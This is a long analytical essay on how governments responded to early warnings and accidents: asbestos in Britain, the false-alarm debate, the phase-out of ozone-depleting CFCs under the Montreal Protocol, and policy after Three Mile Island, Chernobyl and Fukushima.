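The European Environment Agency published two "Late lessons from early warnings" reports, in 2001 and 2013. The first contains fourteen histories of hazards, including Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, which mainly follows events in Britain. According to the chapter, asbestos resists fire and insulates well, and manufacturers were using it in more than 100 products within twenty years of the opening of the first large mine in Canada in 1879. Turner Brothers, which became the leading British manufacturer, had a factory in Rochdale from 1880.

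The first warning about asbestos came in 1898 from Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors. She reported that the dust had injured workers' lungs and that its particles were sharp and jagged like glass under a microscope. She and her colleagues repeated the warning in reports that policymakers received but did not act on. In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old man who had worked in the dustiest room of an asbestos factory. The man said he was the only one still alive of the ten people working there when he arrived. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories were now said to take more care over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease, and nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers.

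The Factory Department looked into asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to act. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930, a government study of 363 British workers reported asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of them and in 66% of those employed for at least twenty years. The true rates were probably higher, because the study left out people who had already quit through illness.

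The government responded in 1931 with the world's first rules on asbestos dust, along with medical checks and compensation. But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and people who installed or removed insulation often breathed more dust than factory workers. Inspectors brought two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

Meanwhile doctors discovered that asbestos also caused cancer. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that Rochdale workers with at least twenty years' exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. Turner Brothers had asked him for the study, but the company's directors tried to suppress it. Five years later, researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare and nearly always fatal cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. They found past exposure to asbestos in 45 of 47 cases, including people who had played on waste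 dumps as children. A few months' exposure could be enough to cause the cancer, which took about forty years to develop. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause.

The British government tightened its asbestos limits in 1969 without taking cancer into account. In 1976, under pressure from a critical official report and television coverage, it set up an inquiry. The inquiry reported in 1979, but ministers carried out its recommendations only after a 1982 documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman with mesothelioma who had worked for a few months in an asbestos factory. The film helped create what the political scientist John Kingdon calls a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Further restrictions followed, and Britain adopted a complete ban in 1998, which took effect in 1999.

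The first credible warning therefore came about twenty years after large-scale use began and 101 years before the ban. Entrenchment is harder to date. It had probably begun by 1900, judging by the number of products, but Turner Brothers' profits rose strongly after 1947 and peaked in 1965 at almost £9 million a year. By the mid-1990s, asbestos cancers were killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain.

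The dilemma explains only part of this delay. Before 1930, officials lacked knowledge largely because they did not look for it. Deane pointed out in 1898 that only comparative death statistics could prove how dangerous a factory was, and that inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect them. A survey would have cost little (a small b in the formula) and had a good chance of revealing the lung disease (a high q), without any need to stop production.

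Cancer was a harder problem because it appeared so long after exposure. By the time anyone could measure the effects of one generation's exposure, factories had usually become less dusty, and managers could claim that present conditions were safe. Nobody could disprove this for another twenty to forty years. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". They also describe a "pensioners' party fallacy", in which workers pointed to healthy retired colleagues at the annual party as proof that asbestos was safe, overlooking those who had died.

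After 1964, ignorance was no longer the main obstacle to controlling asbestos. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, argued in 1967 that asbestos was often irreplaceable and could save more lives than it endangered, but gave little evidence. Some American oil refineries had used mineral wool as insulation since the 1940s, and by the 1970s substitutes existed for most uses of asbestos. According to Gee and Greenberg, industry cartels slowed the spread of these substitutes. Asbestos was also cheap because its price did not include the cost of treating the people it made sick or removing it from buildings.

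A ban on asbestos in 1898 would have been hard to defend. Theatre fires had killed more than 2,000 people in the 1870s and 1880s, and an early advocate of asbestos claimed that fireproofing could have saved nearly all of them. Officials should instead have surveyed the workers and controlled the dust. By 1965 the case for a ban was strong. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban that year, instead of in 1993, would have spared 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims and saved 41 billion guilders. Greenpeace was campaigning against asbestos, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the disease takes forty years to appear, so a 28-year delay was bound to do great harm.

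### False alarms

A collection of disasters cannot show how often warnings are right. The European Environment Agency chose most of its cases because the danger had turned out to be real, and anyone who studied only those cases would conclude that governments should act on every warning. The agency recognised this problem while preparing the 2001 report. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

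Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to fill the gap. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with high confidence, meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, retell the results in the agency's 2013 report. About a third of the cases involved real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third scientists had not settled the question. Most of the rest failed for other reasons, for example because no government had acted. Only four cases qualified:

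- the American decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, required in the United States from 1977
- the US Food and Drug Administration's reluctance to allow food irradiation
- the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that their study labelled many uncertain risks as real without evidence of harm, for instance because nobody knew of a safe level of exposure or because regulators had made deliberately cautious assumptions. A study using such criteria could miss false alarms. Cox's criticism is convincing for the borderline cases, but less so for well-documented harms such as acid rain.

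The definition also excludes harmful false alarms that did not lead to regulation. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, many British parents refused the vaccine. Larger studies found no link, but the episode did not count because health agencies had continued to recommend vaccination. It may also matter that Hansen co-edited the 2013 report, which argues for more precaution.

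Even if all 88 cases were classified perfectly, they would not show how often warnings are false, because the sample came from critics of regulation and included only alleged mistakes. The agency's other histories have the opposite bias. To estimate p, someone would have to list warnings when they first appear, before anyone knows which are true, and check them decades later. Three of the four accepted cases are also poor guides to the losses a mistaken halt would cause, because the maize and vaccine programmes stopped nothing and saccharin stayed on sale.

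But a pause can be sensible even if the danger turns out not to be real. In the worked example, the chance of harm was one in five, so four out of five justified pauses would delay a harmless technology. Critics could correctly say that most pauses were unnecessary, even though the policy as a whole saved money.

This also helps answer an objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious threats before they have proof. Sunstein (2003) argues that a strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. He is right about a rule that forbids every risky step, but the European Environment Agency defends a weaker version, in which the proof required depends on the size of the possible harm, the benefits, the alternatives and the consequences of being wrong in either direction. The agency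 accepts that too much precaution can also be expensive.

The swine flu campaign illustrates how to weigh those costs. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Gerald Ford committed $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion, so if vaccination could prevent a similar one, a chance of a pandemic of about one in thirty would have justified the money. But the outbreak never came, and the campaign, which vaccinated 40 million people, caused some deaths.

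One government adviser had proposed a more reversible plan: make the vaccine, but store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control and some of his colleagues feared that distribution would then take too long. They had reason to worry, because in 1957 health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before flu became widespread. Making the vaccine was a sensible precaution, but giving it to millions of healthy people before any wider outbreak had appeared was harder to justify, since nobody could undo the injections.

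## 1974 to 1996: the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that companies sold from the 1930s for refrigerators, and later for spray cans, air conditioners, plastic foam and the cleaning of electronic parts. They do not burn and are barely poisonous, which made them much safer than the ammonia and sulphur dioxide in earlier refrigerators. But they are hard to remove once they have spread through the atmosphere. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve their use of CFCs and in 1990 to end it, and by 1996 industrial countries had stopped nearly all production.

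### Why the damage outlasts the production

An ozone molecule consists of three oxygen atoms, and most ozone is in the stratosphere, between about 15 and 35 kilometres up. CFCs drift around the lower atmosphere for decades, because nothing there breaks them down. Once they rise high enough, ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms, as NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* explains. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

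Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom to react with another ozone molecule. One atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound. Over Antarctica, clouds of frozen particles form in the winter darkness, and reactions on their surfaces turn the chlorine in those stable compounds back into forms that destroy ozone as soon as the sun returns in spring.

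CFC-12, the most common refrigerant, lasts about 100 years in the air on average, so roughly 1% of it breaks down each year. By 1987 the atmosphere held nearly nine million tonnes. About 90,000 tonnes broke down each year, while people released about 400,000 tonnes. Emissions would have had to fall by more than three-quarters to stop the total from growing. If they had stopped completely, about 60% of the gas would have remained fifty years later. Every year of delay therefore added to a stock that would keep destroying ozone for most of the following century.

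### Spray cans first

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published their warning about CFCs in June 1974. The British scientist James Lovelock had found CFCs in the air in amounts close to the total ever manufactured. Molina and Rowland reasoned that because nothing removed the gases lower in the atmosphere, they must eventually reach the stratosphere and break apart. According to Morris's *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, they called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans that December.

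Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, and manufacturers stressed that the danger was only a theory. In 1975 DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone. But Russell Peterson, a former DuPont chemist who chaired the White House environmental council, argued that "chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty". American consumers were already boycotting CFC sprays.

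Spray cans were easy to regulate because hairspray and deodorant manufacturers could switch to pumps, roll-on applicators or other propellants, some of them cheaper. American regulators announced their plan for a ban in 1976, the year Morris gives for the ban itself. They issued the final rules in March 1978, and these took effect over the following year. Canada and several Nordic countries also banned some uses. In 1980 the European Community settled for a 30% cut in aerosol use and a limit on production capacity that was well above what its factories were making.

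Production of the two main CFCs had been growing by about 10% a year before the warning. It fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1974 to about 600,000 in 1982, then returned to about 800,000 by 1987 as other uses grew. At the old growth rate, it would have more than tripled over those thirteen years (1.1¹³ ≈ 3.5). Growth might have slowed anyway, but the boycotts and bans clearly delayed it considerably, before anyone had proof of harm.

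### The stall

The success with spray cans also made the problem seem solved. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered limiting total CFC production, which would have affected refrigeration, foam and electronics. Manufacturers and their customers formed an alliance to oppose the limit, and the Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981 promising less regulation, did not pursue it.

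The science also seemed to become less alarming. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. Later committees lowered the estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984, as chemists measured the reaction rates more accurately. A government that put off a decision in 1984 could say it was following the best evidence. But all these estimates left out the reactions on frozen clouds, which nobody had thought important. Alan Miller, an environmental lawyer, had told a Senate committee in 1981 that regulators would have to decide under uncertainty and that waiting ten years would cost a great deal.

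Diplomats kept working during the stall. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), led by the Egyptian scientist Mostafa Tolba, had adopted a plan of action in 1977 and set up a committee to review the science. Treaty talks began in 1982. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted all countries to ban CFC sprays, and the European Community wanted them to limit production capacity, so each side was recommending the measure it had already taken.

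The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, signed in March 1985, did not settle this dispute. It committed governments to cooperate on research and exchange information but did not limit any chemical. But the Vienna conference also asked UNEP to continue the talks and to hold another conference, in 1987 if possible, to adopt binding controls.

### A hole that nobody had predicted

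In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was thinning drastically every spring. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, 100 of which would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level temperature and pressure. Before 1979 nobody had recorded less than 220 units. By NASA's figures, the lowest reading over Antarctica was 194 in 1979, 173 in 1982, 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985. Satellites had recorded the decline, but the software that processed their data flagged very low readings as possible errors. Closer attention to those readings could have raised the alarm about two years earlier.

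The hole frightened the public, but it did not prove that CFCs were to blame. Some scientists suspected changes in winds or solar activity. Eighteen researchers who went to Antarctica in 1986 concluded only that chlorine and bromine chemistry "probably" played an important role. Much stronger evidence came in August and September 1987, when a research aircraft flew into the hole and measured high levels of chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the equations above) just where ozone was disappearing. Scientists announced those results two weeks after governments signed the treaty.

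Officials therefore acted on the older theory, and the hole gave them a reason to distrust reassuring models. The US EPA estimated that unchecked growth in CFCs would eventually cause millions of extra skin cancer deaths among Americans alone, and that this harm would far outweigh the cost of controls. Environmentalists had sued the agency for failing to regulate CFCs, and a settlement required it to decide by late 1987 whether to do so. Secretary of State George Shultz supported a strong treaty against the objections of other officials, and Reagan agreed.

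### From half to zero

Formal negotiations began in December 1986 with the United States proposing a freeze followed by the near-elimination of CFCs. The European Community preferred little more than a freeze. On 16 September 1987 about two dozen countries and the Community signed the compromise, the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, after countries accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Two later meetings tightened the limits:

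| Agreement | Required cuts in CFC consumption in industrial countries, from 1986 levels |
|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | Freeze from July 1989, 20% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 |

The Montreal limits alone would have failed, because halving emissions of CFC-12 would still have left about 200,000 tonnes entering the air each year while only 90,000 broke down. But the treaty allowed the limits to be tightened. Expert panels had to review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. A two-thirds majority of the parties could then speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the decision would bind the countries that had voted against it. Amendments, which governments had to ratify, were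 needed only to add new chemicals or change the treaty's institutions.

Governments soon used this procedure. In March 1988 an international panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the populated northern latitudes as well as over Antarctica. In London, governments set an end date for CFCs and added two chlorine-based solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, to the treaty. They also agreed to phase out halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers, which the treaty had originally only frozen. In Copenhagen they brought the end of halon production forward to 1994 and limited hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which many firms were using as temporary substitutes. HCFCs do much less damage than CFCs but still contain chlorine.

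The treaty's trade rules discouraged countries from staying out and taking over the business that members gave up. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members in 1990, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them and importing their refrigerators, air conditioners and other listed products. As more countries joined, non-members lost more of their suppliers and customers.

Poorer countries with low consumption had an extra ten years to comply, but China and India did not consider this enough. Both planned to bring refrigerators to hundreds of millions of people and objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had caused. The London meeting created the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of switching technologies. Rich countries promised $160 million for the first three years, and $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

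Governments worked out both the fund's rules and the trade rules before most developing countries had built many CFC factories. Waiting ten years would have made the phase-out much more expensive.

### Did DuPont lead or follow?

DuPont began looking for alternatives to CFCs after the 1974 warning and identified several promising compounds, among them HFC-134a, a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) that contains no chlorine. It largely stopped the work around 1980, because the substitutes would have cost several times as much as CFCs and customers had no reason to buy them once the threat of regulation faded. This history does not fit the popular account that DuPont supported the treaty because it already had profitable substitutes.

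In September 1986, a year before the treaty, DuPont and the American industry alliance came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs. DuPont said that substitutes could be on the market in about five years if regulation created demand for them. It had compounds that worked in the laboratory, but safety tests were incomplete and it had no factory to make them on a large scale.

DuPont still resisted a complete halt. When three senators asked it to honour its 1975 promise, its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March 1988 that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later the scientific panel reported ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March the company announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether. The first large HFC-134a factories opened around the end of 1990.

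DuPont therefore followed regulation until 1987 and then went further than the treaty, which at that time required only a 50% cut. Its motives in 1986 were largely commercial. American producers expected new rules at home and wanted their European competitors to face the same ones. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2% of its revenue, so it depended on them far less than Grünenthal had on thalidomide. It could also expect to sell the more expensive replacements to the same customers.

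Customers also found solutions that DuPont did not control. Morris notes that companies began to announce complete phase-outs in January 1988. That month the telephone company AT&T presented a solvent derived from citrus fruit that could replace CFCs in cleaning circuit boards. Other companies found they could redesign the process and skip the cleaning. The substitutes resulted mostly from the treaty, and governments in 1987 had to accept a schedule without knowing how industry would meet it.

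### Recovery, and the world without a treaty

Industrial countries ended CFC production in 1996, apart from small exempt uses, and developing countries followed in 2010. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, puts the reduction in all controlled ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%. That figure excludes chemicals used as raw materials for other products, a use the treaty does not restrict.

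The ozone layer has been much slower to respond. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that harmful substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. It also cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which found that ozone should return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica if countries keep to current policies. NASA now puts the Antarctic date in the 2070s. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

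The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about recovery, because the hole grows larger when the polar air is colder and more isolated. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements, after an unusually strong ring of winds formed around Antarctica. Paul Newman, a scientist quoted by the American atmospheric agency NOAA (2026), estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

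One reason for caution is that feedstocks leak more than governments assumed when they exempted them from the phase-out. The assumption was that only 0.5% would leak, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). The same study finds that the actual leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years, as Refindustry's *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery* (2026) reports.

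Cheating has also occurred, but measurements of the air can reveal much of it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which should have been falling, had risen since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions dropped again after the Chinese authorities acted. No comparable measurement could have exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program.

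HFCs, the main replacements, do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries agreed to cut them by 80% by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Multilateral Fund, which now also pays for this work, had a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the next three years, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier rounds. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had said at least $1.2 billion was needed.

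Several research groups have simulated a world without controls on these chemicals. In a 2009 study led by Newman, which Morris cites, production grows by 3% a year. The simulated world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065, when people in a city such as Washington would burn after about five minutes in the summer sun. The atmospheric scientist Laura Revell says in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) that even emissions at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s would have destroyed almost the whole layer by mid-century. The 2009 simulation can't support this stronger claim, because its emissions kept growing.

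These studies show how dangerous CFCs were, but they overstate what this particular treaty achieved, because governments are unlikely to have let the ozone layer disappear over eighty years without acting. A more realistic alternative is a treaty signed five or ten years later, after more CFC factories had opened in Asia. The ozone hole would have been deeper, and the recovery would have stretched well into the next century.

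### Thirteen years or 28 months

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper and 28 months after the ozone hole paper. Counting from the later paper makes the response look faster than it was. Before that paper appeared, the Vienna conference had already chosen 1987 as the target date for a protocol, and UNEP had been preparing for a decade. In the protocol, governments promised only to halve CFC consumption. The first limit applied 50 months after the ozone hole paper, and governments did not decide to end CFC use until the London meeting, 61 months after it.

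In the earlier notation, the 28 months are part of D, the institutions' response time, and do not measure the window from E to C. E came in about 1986, when the American government and DuPont both accepted international limits. C depends on which harm a halt was meant to prevent. Scientists use 1980 as the benchmark for recovery because the hole appeared around then, so only deep cuts in the 1970s could have prevented it. For that harm, C came before E, as with thalidomide. A worldwide ozone collapse was decades away, and a phase-out begun in the late 1990s might still have averted most of it, at greater expense. The window for preventing the collapse was therefore probably more than ten years, and governments acted early in it.

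Thirteen years is the more useful figure for anyone planning a similar halt, because it includes the years in which scientists improved the theory, diplomats learned each other's positions and chemists found the first substitutes. Without that work, the hole would have caused alarm, but no treaty would have been ready. The responses to nuclear reactor accidents also suggest that a shock leads to an agreement much faster when the institutions already exist.

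The thirteen years were still longer than necessary. A worldwide ban on CFC sprays would have been cheap by 1978, yet in 1986 sprays still made up more than a quarter of the world's CFC use. Banning the gases in refrigerators then would have been wrong, because nothing as safe was available and people needed to keep food and medicines cold. A limit on total production, such as the one the EPA considered in 1980, would have let refrigerator makers keep using CFCs while giving DuPont a reason to finish its research on substitutes. The ozone hole would probably still have formed, but it would have been shallower, and the substitutes could have been ready when Farman and his colleagues reported it.

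## 1979 to 2023: what governments did after nuclear reactor accidents

Diplomats had been preparing a treaty to protect the ozone layer for years when the ozone hole alarmed the public in 1985. Three accidents at nuclear power stations caused similar alarm: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. After Three Mile Island, the United States made its safety rules stricter. Chernobyl led to two treaties on emergencies, neither of which shut down any reactors. After Fukushima, Germany passed a law closing all its reactors.

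### How attention rises and fades

John Kingdon based his theory of policy windows, published in 1984, on the American federal government. He described three "streams" that run largely independently: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists develop, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups (Cairney and Zahariadis, *Multiple streams analysis*, 2016). The three seldom come together for long, and most policy windows close before anyone has used them.

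Attention can shift within days, but a workable proposal takes years to develop. Specialists circulate drafts, hold hearings and trim their ideas until they look feasible, affordable and acceptable to politicians. So the proposal usually has to exist before the event that makes people want it. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs", who may be politicians or lobbyists, keep a favourite proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to.

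A policy window opens when politicians are able to act, even if the damage has already happened and a halt would come too late. They may then adopt a bad proposal because it is the one available. The theory is hard to refute, since anyone can say after a law passes that the streams must have met. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether researchers can turn such a flexible metaphor into something measurable. Still, the theory implies that an accident will change little if nobody has a proposal ready.

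In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs explained why public attention to a problem fades, dividing the "issue-attention cycle" into five stages. At first only experts and a few interest groups worry about the problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. In the third stage people realise that the solution would be expensive and take something away from millions of them. Some then become discouraged or bored, and another issue draws the public's attention. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, but any agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive.

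Downs thought the public loses interest in problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many others, and are no longer exciting. Reactor accidents fit this description well, because few people live near the plant, almost everyone uses electricity, and television crews leave when the danger passes.

Peters and Hogwood tested the idea on 2,071 changes to American federal organisations between 1933 and 1982 (*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985). In five policy areas with a peak in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Their figures for the 1930s cover only seven years, which exaggerates the difference somewhat. Even so, campaigners who obtain a law or an agency while people are alarmed can expect it to remain after the alarm fades.

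### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure, made worse by faulty equipment and operators' mistakes, partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died immediately, but about 140,000 people left the area. Officials had contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier.

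President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, then tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. In December 1979 the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and compare their performance.

Foreign governments studied the 1979 Three Mile Island accident but did not negotiate a treaty. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, attributes this to the lack of harm outside the United States and to American regulators' ability to fix the faults themselves. In 1982, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body for nuclear cooperation, began sending teams to review plants, but only in countries that invited them.

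Between 1980 and 1984 American companies cancelled many planned reactors, and regulators approved no new ones until 2012. The industry was already in trouble before the 1979 accident. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, finds that each doubling of nuclear capacity cut construction costs by a roughly constant fraction until about 1970. Costs then rose, which Korzekwa attributes to regulation and public opposition. Demand for electricity also weakened. American use had grown by about 7% a year before the oil crisis of 1973 and grew much more slowly after it, so companies had ordered more power stations than they needed and were cancelling reactors well before 1979.

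The Three Mile Island accident most likely made struggling projects slower and more expensive, and deterred the few companies that might still have ordered a reactor. Some economists think it hardly mattered. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) points out that the number of American plants kept growing after the accident, and Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) draws the same conclusion from the paper's data. But a count of operating plants can't show how many orders the accident discouraged, because a reactor took about ten years to build and the ones that opened in the early 1980s had been ordered long before it.

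### Chernobyl and the two conventions

On 26 April 1986 explosions destroyed reactor 4 at Chernobyl, and the burning core released radioactive material for about nine days. The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents. Two days after the explosion, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected unusually high radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure. About 70% of the fallout landed on Soviet Belarus, but rain also carried some to the ground in Scandinavia, the Alps and the Scottish Highlands. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people at first and resettled another 210,000 after 1990.

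On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments meeting at the IAEA adopted two conventions. The first requires a country that has a nuclear accident likely to affect its neighbours to promptly tell them and the IAEA what happened, when and where. The second sets out how a country can ask for emergency help, but does not oblige anyone to provide it. The notification convention entered into force that October and the assistance convention the following February.

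The IAEA made this speed possible. The Soviet Union was already a member, the staff included nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the agency had issued non-binding guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The Option Space argues that governments would otherwise have needed years to set up a forum that both sides in the Cold War trusted. This is plausible, and the earlier guidelines fit Kingdon's theory.

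But governments agreed to the conventions quickly mainly because they required so little. No government had to close a reactor, change its design or admit inspectors. Governments could choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, embarrassed by its own secrecy, had a strong reason to promise to give warning next time. The first of Chernobyl's undamaged reactors was running again that autumn, and the last did not close until December 2000.

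Negotiations on reactor safety took far longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety only in 1994, eight years after the accident, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports rather than on binding technical standards. Plant operators moved faster. In 1989 they formed a worldwide association modelled on the American institute, and engineers modified the remaining reactors of the Chernobyl type. Lithuania had two of these, and the European Union could demand their closure because it was offering membership in return. The second shut at the end of 2009.

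### Did Chernobyl stop nuclear power?

After Chernobyl, some countries restricted nuclear power. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, and the country had closed its last reactors by 1990. In Ukraine, huge protests in 1989 combined fear of reactors with anger at Soviet rule. Parliament imposed a moratorium on new reactors in 1990 but lifted it in 1993. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* describes how independence made reactors essential to the country's energy supply, while inflation and empty shops left people worrying about food. Ukraine's case closely follows Downs's cycle, including the arrival of a more urgent problem.

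Makarin and colleagues find a sharp and lasting slowdown in the growth of nuclear power worldwide after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, mostly in democracies. They estimate, as quoted by Marginal Revolution, that the accident left the world with 389 fewer plants than it would otherwise have had. About 440 reactors operate today. The estimate probably overstates the accident's effect. Companies had ordered few reactors since the mid-1970s, so openings would have dropped in the late 1980s anyway, and the collapse in oil prices in 1986 made fossil fuels more attractive. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also treats the accident as only one factor.

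Makarin and colleagues have better evidence that rival industries used the Chernobyl accident to oppose nuclear power. Fossil fuel companies gave more to American congressional campaigns after the accident, and the members who received the money became more likely to vote against nuclear power. Before the accident, donations had no such association with votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to speak about other safety issues. So entrenched interests can also support a halt, if the technology competes with theirs.

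The slowdown also reduced safety. With few new reactors opening, operators kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and Makarin and colleagues found that these plants were more likely to have accidents. Halting new construction while existing machines keep running may leave the most dangerous ones in use. Makarin and colleagues also estimate that the extra air pollution from fossil fuels led to the loss of 318 million years of life, but they warn readers not to take that number literally.

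### Germany after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Three days later the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, announced a three-month moratorium on her government's plan to run German reactors for longer. The next day she and the leaders of the German states with nuclear plants agreed to shut the country's seven oldest reactors for those three months. An eighth was already out of service. On 30 June the German parliament voted to keep all eight closed and to shut the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. The law took effect on 6 August, less than five months after the accident.

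Germany could act so quickly because it had already decided once to give up nuclear power. Opposition had been strong since the 1970s and was one of the founding causes of the Green party. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed on a phase-out with the electricity companies, and the agreement became law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and capped the amount of electricity each existing one could produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. The last reactor would have closed in the early 2020s.

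Merkel's centre-right coalition extended those working lives by an average of twelve years in the autumn of 2010, about half a year before Fukushima, as van Hoeve notes in *After the Fukushima Dust Settled*. In 2011 parliament therefore mostly restored the earlier schedule, with fixed closing dates. The extension had been unpopular, and a state election was due on 27 March in Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed for almost 58 years. The party lost the state to a coalition led by the Greens.

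The problem, the proposal and the politics had coincided. *Germany and the nuclear energy issue post-Fukushima* (Deuker, 2020), a student thesis based partly on expert interviews, finds that Kingdon's theory explains both this decision and the country's muted response to Chernobyl. Far more fallout reached Germany in 1986 than in 2011, but in 1986 the country had no earlier phase-out law to restore.

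Countries without such a plan reacted differently. According to *Atomkraft Nein Danke*, another student thesis, France and the United States made a few safety reforms, and Britain approved new construction that July. Japan aimed to phase out nuclear power by 2040 but later began restarting its reactors. At the IAEA, governments agreed only to a non-binding action plan.

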